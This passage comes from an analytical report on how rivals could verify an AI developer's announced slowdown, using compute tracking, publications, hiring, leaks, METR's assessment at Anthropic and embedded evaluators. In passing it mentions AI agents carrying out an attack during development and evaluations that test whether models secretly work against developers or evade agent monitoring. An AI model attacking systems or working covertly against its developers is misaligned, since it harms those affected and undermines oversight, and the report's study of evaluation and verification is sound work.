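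Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that states might, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. Even without an inspection, a foreign state with thermal satellite images might notice a large site cooling. But the owner would lose customer revenue as well as training, and no laboratory slowing down alone has offered to switch off its chips.

### When capacity and progress diverge

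Even if outsiders knew how much compute a developer used for training, they could misjudge its progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable. OpenAI appears to have gained more from post-training a smaller model than it would have from a larger pretraining run. A rival that measured only the size of training runs might have wrongly reported a slowdown.

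In autumn 2026 the evidence was misleading in the other direction. Epoch AI's database shows capacity at New Carlisle rising from 686,000 to 818,000 H100-equivalents on October 19. At Lake Mariner, another site it associates with Anthropic, capacity rose from 59,000 to 293,000 on October 31. The dates are estimates, but a rival watching these sites would have seen Anthropic add about a third of Colossus 2's capacity within two weeks, while the company was telling investors that it had slowed down. The new capacity could be consistent with a slowdown, because Anthropic ordered the chips long before it postponed the run.

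A long slowdown in buying compute would eventually show up in construction. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. If developers stopped ordering new capacity, that growth would level off, but probably only after they finished the buildings already under way.

### Finding a hidden site

Epoch AI's 46% coverage is a share of compute, so it doesn't give the chance that a rival would find a hidden site where a developer was training a model. Many of the sites it covers belong to companies that announced them, and a hidden site would be harder to find. However, an intelligence agency has better satellites than a research group, and can also use informants and intercepted messages.

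The size of the site depends on the size of the run and the time available. The table uses the same assumptions about chips as the 17-day calculation.

| Training run | Duration | Chips needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 operations (Grok 4) | 17 days | 676,000 | 946 MW |
| Same | 90 days | 129,000 | 180 MW |
| Same | One year | 32,000 | 44 MW |
| Ten times larger | 90 days | 1,290,000 | 1,800 MW |
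| Ten times larger | One year | 317,000 | 444 MW |

A secret site of 1,800 MW would be larger than any data center now operating, and its construction, power supply and cooling would be hard to miss. A 44 MW site might fit inside an existing factory or warehouse with its own electricity supply. A developer can therefore hide a run much more easily if it accepts a smaller model or a longer wait, but either reduces what it gains by cheating.

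The developer could also split the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might train a large model together over long-distance connections. Each group would need only about 7 MW. Seven groups could complete the one-year run in the table if distance caused no slowdown, but in practice the developer would need more groups or more time. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the unusual data transfers between such sites, but thinks a skilled adversary might evade detection.

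For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them at the source and ask where each one went. Counting chips after they leave the factories is less precise. Epoch AI's 99 data centers had a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts at the end of November. If their share of world capacity was 46% in power as well as compute, about 18 gigawatts was elsewhere. A hidden 180-megawatt site would be 1% of that remainder, far too small to detect by subtracting the known sites from the world total.

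Barnett is more optimistic about the present than the future. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centers, which makes it easier to track. But smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military sites that could hold AI chips.

A state could more plausibly hide a data center than an American company that has announced a slowdown. Anthropic would need suppliers, builders and an electricity source for a secret data center, and any of them might reveal it. It could avoid that risk by starting the postponed run on chips it already rents at a known site, where a satellite image would look the same whether or not the run had started.

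## Publications and hiring as evidence

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from American journals. He correctly inferred that the United States was secretly working on a nuclear weapon. Papers and staffing can reveal research that satellites miss, because researchers can develop ideas without a large building. But missing papers are hard to interpret, because researchers stop publishing both when a project becomes secret and when it is abandoned.

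### Flyorov's missing papers

Flyorov had reason to expect foreign physicists to discuss his work, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by neutrons. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the American weapons scientist Herbert York, who wrote that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under development.

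The Soviet Union had stopped its fission research after the German invasion of June 1941. Flyorov sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, a letter with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov didn't answer, Flyorov wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work.

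A 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* dates this letter to April 1942. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, dates it to mid-1942 and adds that British and German papers had disappeared too. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, and Shamberg thinks it was not decisive.

Soviet intelligence had better evidence. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran the scientific department of its foreign service, had also noticed the missing articles and asked his officers abroad to find out where the research was going on. Spies in London passed on a British committee's conclusion that a bomb was feasible. Stalin at first suspected that such reports were a trick to divert resources from the war. On September 28, 1942, his government ordered physicists to resume work on uranium, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk,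 Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). The Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, a page of translated Soviet documents, credits both the scientists and the spies. The project was still small in April 1944, when Kurchatov's laboratory had only 74 employees. Stalin began an all-out effort after Hiroshima removed any doubt about the evidence.

Flyorov's reasoning worked in 1942 but would have misled him two years earlier. The historian Spencer Weart found that physicists had censored themselves. One group tried to restrict knowledge of chain reactions in the spring of 1939, and the censorship became fairly complete more than a year later. In 1940 the US government had not yet decided to build a bomb, so the missing papers reflected physicists' caution.

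Outsiders can notice missing papers only if they could read the earlier ones. In 1941 the Soviet Union was the country that had really stopped working on fission, and its journals would have had little new to report on it either. But few Western physicists could have drawn any conclusion from that, because by then Soviet scientists published mostly in journals that were not widely translated.

### Google DeepMind's publication limits

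Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to Zeta Alpha figures reported by Sifted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

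Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the story. DeepMind was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory now releasing the transformer papers, the Google work that underlies nearly all current language models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the laboratory also held back results that made Google's models look weak and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind answered that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the new process spared researchers wasted effort.

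By 2026 a laboratory could publish a lot while disclosing little about its methods. For example, a rival reading Anthropic's long system card for Mythos Preview would have learned much more about the finished model than about the company's current research.

A drop in the number of papers fits secrecy, commercial caution and a real slowdown equally well. The six-month hold alone could cause one. Suppose a laboratory finishes ten strategic papers a month and had always published them at once. Under the hold, none appear for six months, and then ten a month appear again, each six months old. A rival who counted papers would see a halt followed by a recovery, even though the pace of research never changed.

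The hold would also hide a real slowdown. If the laboratory stopped this research in November 2026, papers it had already finished would keep appearing until May 2027. Anthropic's six-week delay would have ended months before anyone could see a gap in publications.

The subjects of the missing papers are a little more informative than their number. A secretive laboratory would hold back methods that others could copy, and a commercially cautious one would also hold back embarrassing comparisons. A laboratory that had moved researchers from capabilities to safety should publish fewer papers on new capabilities and more on safety. But the laboratory chooses what to release, so it could easily create any of these patterns deliberately.

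### Why silence looks like activity

Outsiders have tended to treat missing papers as evidence of hidden work, as Flyorov and Kvasnikov did in the 1940s. In 2025 Slashdot and Sherwood News presented DeepMind's limits on publishing as a way to protect Google's competitive position. In The Next Web, the head of the startup Iris.ai warned that the limits would stifle AI innovation. None of the three outlets suggested that DeepMind itself was doing less research.

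This reaction is reasonable for a rival because the two possible mistakes aren't equally harmful. Suppose that mistaking a secret project for a halt is ten times as harmful to the rival as the effort it would waste by mistaking a halt for a secret project. The rival should then act as if the project exists whenever it thinks the probability is above about 9%. Missing papers can keep the probability above that level even if they are weak evidence.

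A laboratory that slows down and publishes less at the same time may look more threatening. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2026, because it gave protection against theft as a reason for delaying its pretraining run. Stricter secrecy is a sensible precaution against theft, but it also removes evidence that rivals could use to check that the company has slowed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency collects and analyzes scientific literature to check on countries' nuclear activities, doing systematically what Flyorov did on his own. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests adapting this practice to AI. He expects it to catch people who break the rules openly, for instance because they believe in publishing, rather than anyone running a covert project.

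### Job ads, profiles and visa filings

A laboratory that publishes nothing still has to recruit, and rivals may be able to track whom it hires. Scher estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier AI number in the tens of thousands, few enough for a determined rival to follow many of them by name. Hiring is also useful evidence because research on algorithms may need very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers made about half of them with fewer than eight H100 chips or the equivalent. A satellite could not detect a project that small, but a rival might notice that three well-known specialists had joined the same company.

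| Source | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job ads | Teams a company wants to expand, and the skills it needs | One ad may cover many hires or none, and ads cost almost nothing to post |
| Professional profiles | Arrivals, departures and sometimes a person's team | People update them late, and OpenAI and Anthropic give much of their technical staff the same general title |
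| US visa filings | Employer, job title, workplace and pay for some foreign workers | They leave out citizens and permanent residents, and a filing does not prove that anyone started work |
| Departures | Who left, often for which competitor | People leave successful teams as well as failing ones |

Outsiders can seldom measure how well these sources track a laboratory's direction, because that requires knowing what the laboratory was actually doing. Anthropic's prospectus allows a small test because it shows roughly when the company decided to delay its run. Anyone who had saved Anthropic's job ads could check whether it advertised for fewer pretraining researchers that autumn. But there is little reason to expect a drop, because recruiting a specialist takes months and Anthropic would want the same people in January. Hiring data are better suited to detecting a change of direction that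 lasts a year or more, such as a company giving up on large pretraining runs.

Rivals also learn from the people they fail to hire. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Almost every time, he says, those companies become more interested in the practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. But the recruits chose Anthropic before they started work there, so they can't confirm that it does what it promised.

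All these sources will become less useful as AI takes over more of the research. Scher points out that AI systems are very easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. A company can add 1,000 AI agents to a project without posting job ads or filing visa forms.

### Checking a staff move

Most of the sources in the table would not show a change like Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and security work in the autumn of 2026. The company had no need to advertise jobs it was filling internally, nobody left, and an engineer who keeps the same title and workplace would probably not need a new visa filing.

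Only the engineers' own profiles might show the change. Suppose 70 of 100 transferred engineers have public profiles, 30% of those update them within two months, and a third of the updates name the new team. An outsider would then see seven changes, which could easily happen in two months at a company of about 5,300 people without any special policy.

An observer who already knew the researchers' names could learn more by tracking their work. People who had published on reinforcement learning might start to publish safety papers or give talks on security. That evidence would be hard to fake for dozens of people at once, but it would take many months to appear.

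Even if outsiders confirmed every transfer, Anthropic's research might not have slowed. The company could hire 100 new engineers to replace those who moved. It could also give more of the work to Claude, which was already writing most of its code. A promise about the size of the pretraining and reinforcement learning teams would therefore be more useful than a count of people moved. An embedded evaluator could check it against payroll records and lists of who can access the training code.

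Without an evaluator, the company could ask employees to vouch for the change. Scher describes a scheme in which five or more people from different divisions sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. He considers it easy to carry out but useless against a highly competent adversary. If the company used it to confirm a staff move, several named people would at least be responsible for a false claim, and some might refuse to sign.

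Anthropic could move the same people back within weeks, because they would still work for the company and would remember most of the code. The product engineers it reassigned in the summer were already due to go back once their teams met security criteria. In costly-signaling terms, a transfer is an installment cost, since Anthropic loses the engineers' usual work only while they are away. Outsiders would probably miss the return as well, so a rival could not safely assume in February that engineers transferred in November were still away.

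Lending the engineers to an outside organization for a fixed one-year term would be harder to reverse. The host could confirm that they had arrived and would notice if they left early. But Anthropic would lose control of their work, and the host would have to protect whatever they knew about Anthropic's models.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

Insiders can supply the dates, plans and reasons that job ads leave out. The public learned about DeepMind's six-month hold from scientists who talked to a newspaper, and about Meta's missed targets for Behemoth from people inside the company. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering probably the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

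Former employees' knowledge goes out of date. An engineer who left Anthropic in September could describe its plans for a November run but could not say whether the run had started. Former employees who speak to reporters may also be unhappier than those who don't, which is a reason to trust their dates more than their accounts of the company's motives.

The absence of leaks is also evidence against a secret run, and it is stronger when more people would have to keep the secret. If each person who knows about a run has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given period, the chance that at least one does is 63% for 200 people and 10% for 20. This assumes that they decide independently. The chance would be lower if managers had given all 200 the same convincing cover story. Automation also makes a leak less likely, because a run that needs fewer engineers has fewer people who could expose it.

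Insiders' information can also be false. Lavrenti Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, feared that the British had planted the reports his spies sent. When Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, Soviet scientists checked all of it independently. A rival that received a leaked training schedule could not do the same, because no experiment in its own laboratory would show what Anthropic's chips were doing in November. A company that wanted to look restrained could leak a false schedule on purpose.

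Confidentiality agreements discourage honest insiders from speaking out. Laboratories treat training plans as trade secrets, so an engineer who revealed one to a reporter could lose their job and face a lawsuit. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms also let it threaten the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticize the company. It dropped those terms after they became public. Former employees may still own shares that would lose value if they caused a scandal.

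US law protects some disclosures. A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher notes that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An Anthropic employee who knew that the delay described in the prospectus was invented could report it to the commission, because a false statement to investors would be a securities matter. Since January 2026, California has also protected certain AI safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. But starting a training run on schedule after promising to wait may be neither illegal nor obviously dangerous, so an engineer who exposed the broken promise in a blog post might have no protection.

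These laws also send the information to regulators instead of rivals. The commission keeps tips confidential while it investigates, and a Chinese laboratory or ministry has no right to see them. OpenAI or DeepSeek would probably learn that Anthropic had faked its delay only if the commission brought a case, which could take years.

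## METR's assessment inside Anthropic, August to October 2026

Rivals can learn what a laboratory is doing without a whistleblower if the laboratory invites outsiders in and lets them publish what they find. Anthropic did this in 2026 with METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR's staff spent eleven weeks measuring how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. They found that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR was not checking a slowdown, but an evaluator doing so would need much the same records and would face the same argument with the company over what to publish.

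### What METR could see and publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the information it received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in each kind of training, past efficiency gains in pretraining and RL, headcount, the amount of code each team wrote, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about fifteen key employees.

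Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some subjects. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR also never ran the unreleased models, because it neither requested nor received access to them. Its findings therefore depend on Anthropic's own records. Falsifying those records would have been difficult, since the scores, computing figures and interviews would all have had to agree, but METR could not rule it out by testing the models itself.

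METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data. Donations fund METR's work, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL.

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the text. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

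### Twice as fast, with wide margins

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that team members disagreed with one another.

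Part of the evidence is a benchmark index called AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index gives every model a capability, *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and chooses values that best explain the scores that the models actually achieved:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

The slope *s* determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. With an illustrative slope of 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and models 10, 20 and 30 points better should score 73%, 88% and 95%. The index can therefore compare models that took different tests, and a small improvement near the top of a benchmark counts as a large gain in capability.

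Anthropic's models had gained points on AECI about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult tasks are distributed within benchmarks, its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because newer models score near the top of many benchmarks, where the value of a small improvement depends on the hardest questions.

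METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is probably too low.

METR also said its overall estimate may be too high, because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It said the estimate may instead be too low, because some growth rates appeared to have risen again recently.

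The focus on checkable tasks is the most serious of these problems for anyone who wants to know how soon dangerous systems will arrive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He found that AI was progressing much more slowly on real research work than the forecasts implied. He could not make the same comparison for Anthropic, which had not released data of similar quality. METR's estimate may therefore be right about benchmarks and still overstate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at open-ended work.

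### How much of the gain came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but called this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, it would have moved at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

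The interviews supported this estimate but did not settle it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

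The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short notes that was still growing in November 2026. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when models trained with large-scale RL to reason at length first appeared. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that change, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models had a similar jump in their rate of improvement in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was getting the same benefit from RL a year later.

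If RL caused the speedup, Anthropic should continue at its new speed, but if AI's help with research caused it, each better model should speed up work on the next one. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

On METR's figures, a laboratory that stopped using AI in its research would fall from twice its old speed to 1.2 times, a loss of 40%, while on nostalgebraist's reading it would lose much less. Outsiders can hardly see such a restriction, but METR had records of how much Anthropic spent on AI agents over time, and a ban on using them for research would probably show up in those records within days.

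### What outsiders could have inferred

People who had only public information tended to underestimate Anthropic's speed. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic's published estimate rose during the autumn, from 1.5 times or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR attributed its higher figure of 1.9 to including newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

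The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR could place them on the same timeline as released models because it knew when Anthropic had made each one available to most of its staff.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single leap when Mythos appeared and no other change in speed. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways, including with public models only, and found that a middle position fitted the data quite well, with a leap at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

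A single leap and a lasting increase in speed can look the same for months and then diverge. On dprkay's reading of the chart, Anthropic was gaining about 29 index points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the change. Suppose one laboratory leaps 7 points and then returns to 15 a year, while another gains a steady 29 a year. After six months, both have gained 14.5 points. After 18 months, the first has gained 29.5 and the second 43.5. A rival that mistook the second laboratory for the first would then be 14 points further behind than it expected, which is almost a year of progress at the old speed.

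But two of the unreleased entries on the chart have the same dates as public models and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which dprkay calculates is about three weeks of progress. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published its findings, and Model 4 may have been an early version of one of them. In this case the public was missing a few months of evidence, enough to hide a change in speed but not a whole generation of models.

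Anthropic's public statements were also less informative than its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa compared this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

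This is the clearest benefit of METR's access for anyone trying to verify a company's claims. Anthropic's public statement was arguably true but led readers to expect the company to move more slowly, and only someone who had read both versions could have corrected that impression.

### Speeding up while calling for a slowdown

Amodei published his first call to slow down on September 12, a month into METR's assessment. The Associated Press opened its story with the contrast between the call and the assessment, and Infobae ran a headline saying that Anthropic had not put the brakes on AI. METR's evidence cannot support that headline, because nearly all of it concerns the year before Amodei's call. His essay also agrees with the assessment on the facts. The first reason he gave for slowing down was AI's rapid advance since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's role in building new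 models.

METR's result is more useful as a baseline. Someone could repeat the measurement in a year to see whether Anthropic had slowed down, but this would not detect a brief slowdown. At 29 points a year, stopping completely for six weeks would set Anthropic back 3.3 points. Postponing the run from November to January would set it back only about 0.2 points, if Lifland is right that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days. That is far less than the gap between two versions of the same generation of models. The confidence interval is also wide, at roughly 23 to 43 points a year, so Anthropic could slow by a fifth and still be within it.

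To confirm a slowdown, an evaluator would do better to check when runs started and how many chips they used. METR had Anthropic's computing figures for each kind of training, so it probably could have answered a question about a particular run while it was at Anthropic. But its last day there was October 29, and the run was due in November.

### The redactions

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic did not change METR's main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data it had seen. The stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the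 confidential information. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right tradeoff and promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis.

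Not all critics objected to the secrecy itself. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers read the evidence without publishing it. Brinsa was more worried about timing, because if models help build their successors, oversight would be most useful in the months between an internal advance and its disclosure. In his comment, dprkay suspected that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly, though he did not accuse METR of bad faith and noted that it had been unable to share most of what it knew.

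McCandlish's argument is strong for this assessment, because an explanation of why Anthropic sped up would be valuable to every competitor. It is weaker for a slowdown, because competitors would learn nothing about how to train a model from a statement that no run above a certain size began before January 15. The statement would reveal something about Anthropic's schedule, though, and the company has said it can't publicly share commercially sensitive information such as details of its compute and training. An evaluator assessing a slowdown would therefore probably have to publish its verdict without the supporting records, as METR did here.

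### What a rival or Beijing could learn

A rival that can't see the evidence has to judge whether METR is credible. METR's findings are easier to believe because some of them embarrassed Anthropic. METR wrote that the company had understated its acceleration to the public and had then removed most of the key evidence. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please the company would have left out both points. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast, so a rival should not treat the main finding as an admission against Anthropic's interests.

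In September, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and not independent enough to restrain Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR's criticisms of Anthropic in November weaken the charge that it would hide bad news, but they don't answer the objection about authority.

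The effect of this distrust can be calculated by extending the opening worked example. The rival began with probabilities of 20% for restraint, 50% for failure or shortage and 30% for concealment, and an inspector then reported that no large training run was under way. In the extended version, the rival is unsure whether the inspector is reliable and assumes that an unreliable one would report the same thing whatever it found.

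| Chance that the inspector is reliable | Restraint | Failure or shortage | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| 90% | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| 30% | 23% | 52% | 25% |

OpenAI might belong in the second row, because it has worked with METR for years and can judge its competence directly. Beijing might belong in the third, because METR is an American organization that chose its staff without Chinese involvement and relied on an American company for access. The same honest report could therefore nearly remove OpenAI's suspicion of a secret run while barely affecting Beijing's. A state that wanted stronger assurance would need its own inspectors.

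Chinese readers of METR's November findings would probably believe that an American laboratory was speeding up, because the claim fits what Amodei and OpenAI had already said and gives China a reason to hurry. In explaining the redactions, Anthropic also revealed to every competitor that it had found methods worth copying. Chinese laboratories could learn from METR that these methods did not depend on faster growth in training compute, which is encouraging for companies short of chips. The redactions kept the methods secret but made Anthropic a more attractive target for spies.

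### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

METR's eleven-week assessment began before Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and McCandlish described the two as separate. Amodei's promise is broader. He wants evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how models are trained, and he compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic made this commitment unilaterally, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

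Evaluators had their own reasons to want such access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents carried it out much earlier in development. It would also miss most kinds of slowdown, which happen before there is a finished model to test.

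In late September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) paraphrases the relevant clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the pledge is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish. As paraphrased, the pledge sets no minimum level of access, so a company could satisfy it by letting an auditor read a safety policy or by letting one examine training records.

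Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares, but its arrangement with Accenture seems hard to reconcile with the letter.

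On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access as well. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, except to user data, legal material and information about the design of its models. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (roughly, "Anthropic gives six people from METR employee-like access"; 春夏冬, 2026) adds that they received company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot block METR from publishing its risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

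Six people may be too few for a general audit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that the comparison with banks works against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. This is a strong objection, but checking a specific promise takes much less work. One evaluator with access to the job records might be able to confirm that a particular run had not started.

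On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far and test the monitoring of its agents. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, which OpenAI did not mention.

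The terms on which evaluators can publish differ between the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Staff | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time equivalents | Any non-public information |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, announced October 15 | Six | Information in narrow categories defined in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 16 | Six, for four months | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |

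METR's new terms at Anthropic are better than its old ones, provided Anthropic interprets the categories narrowly. Apollo has an unusual extra restriction that bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a paused run had quietly restarted, Apollo would have to find the run in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and a rival would learn a good deal from a refusal to confirm a statement about a training pause.

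METR's work at OpenAI could help rivals verify a pause, although its agreement does not mention this use. METR will sample saved versions of the model from the largest RL run, so it should notice if that run stops or restarts. When OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold in August, outsiders had no evidence beyond the company's own statement. But METR's access in this first phase covers only one selected run, so it could not say whether OpenAI was training another model elsewhere.

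OpenAI later published data on how its models' perplexity has changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a fall usually means better pretraining. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. Rivals can read the figures themselves instead of relying on an evaluator's summary, but they still have to trust OpenAI's measurements.

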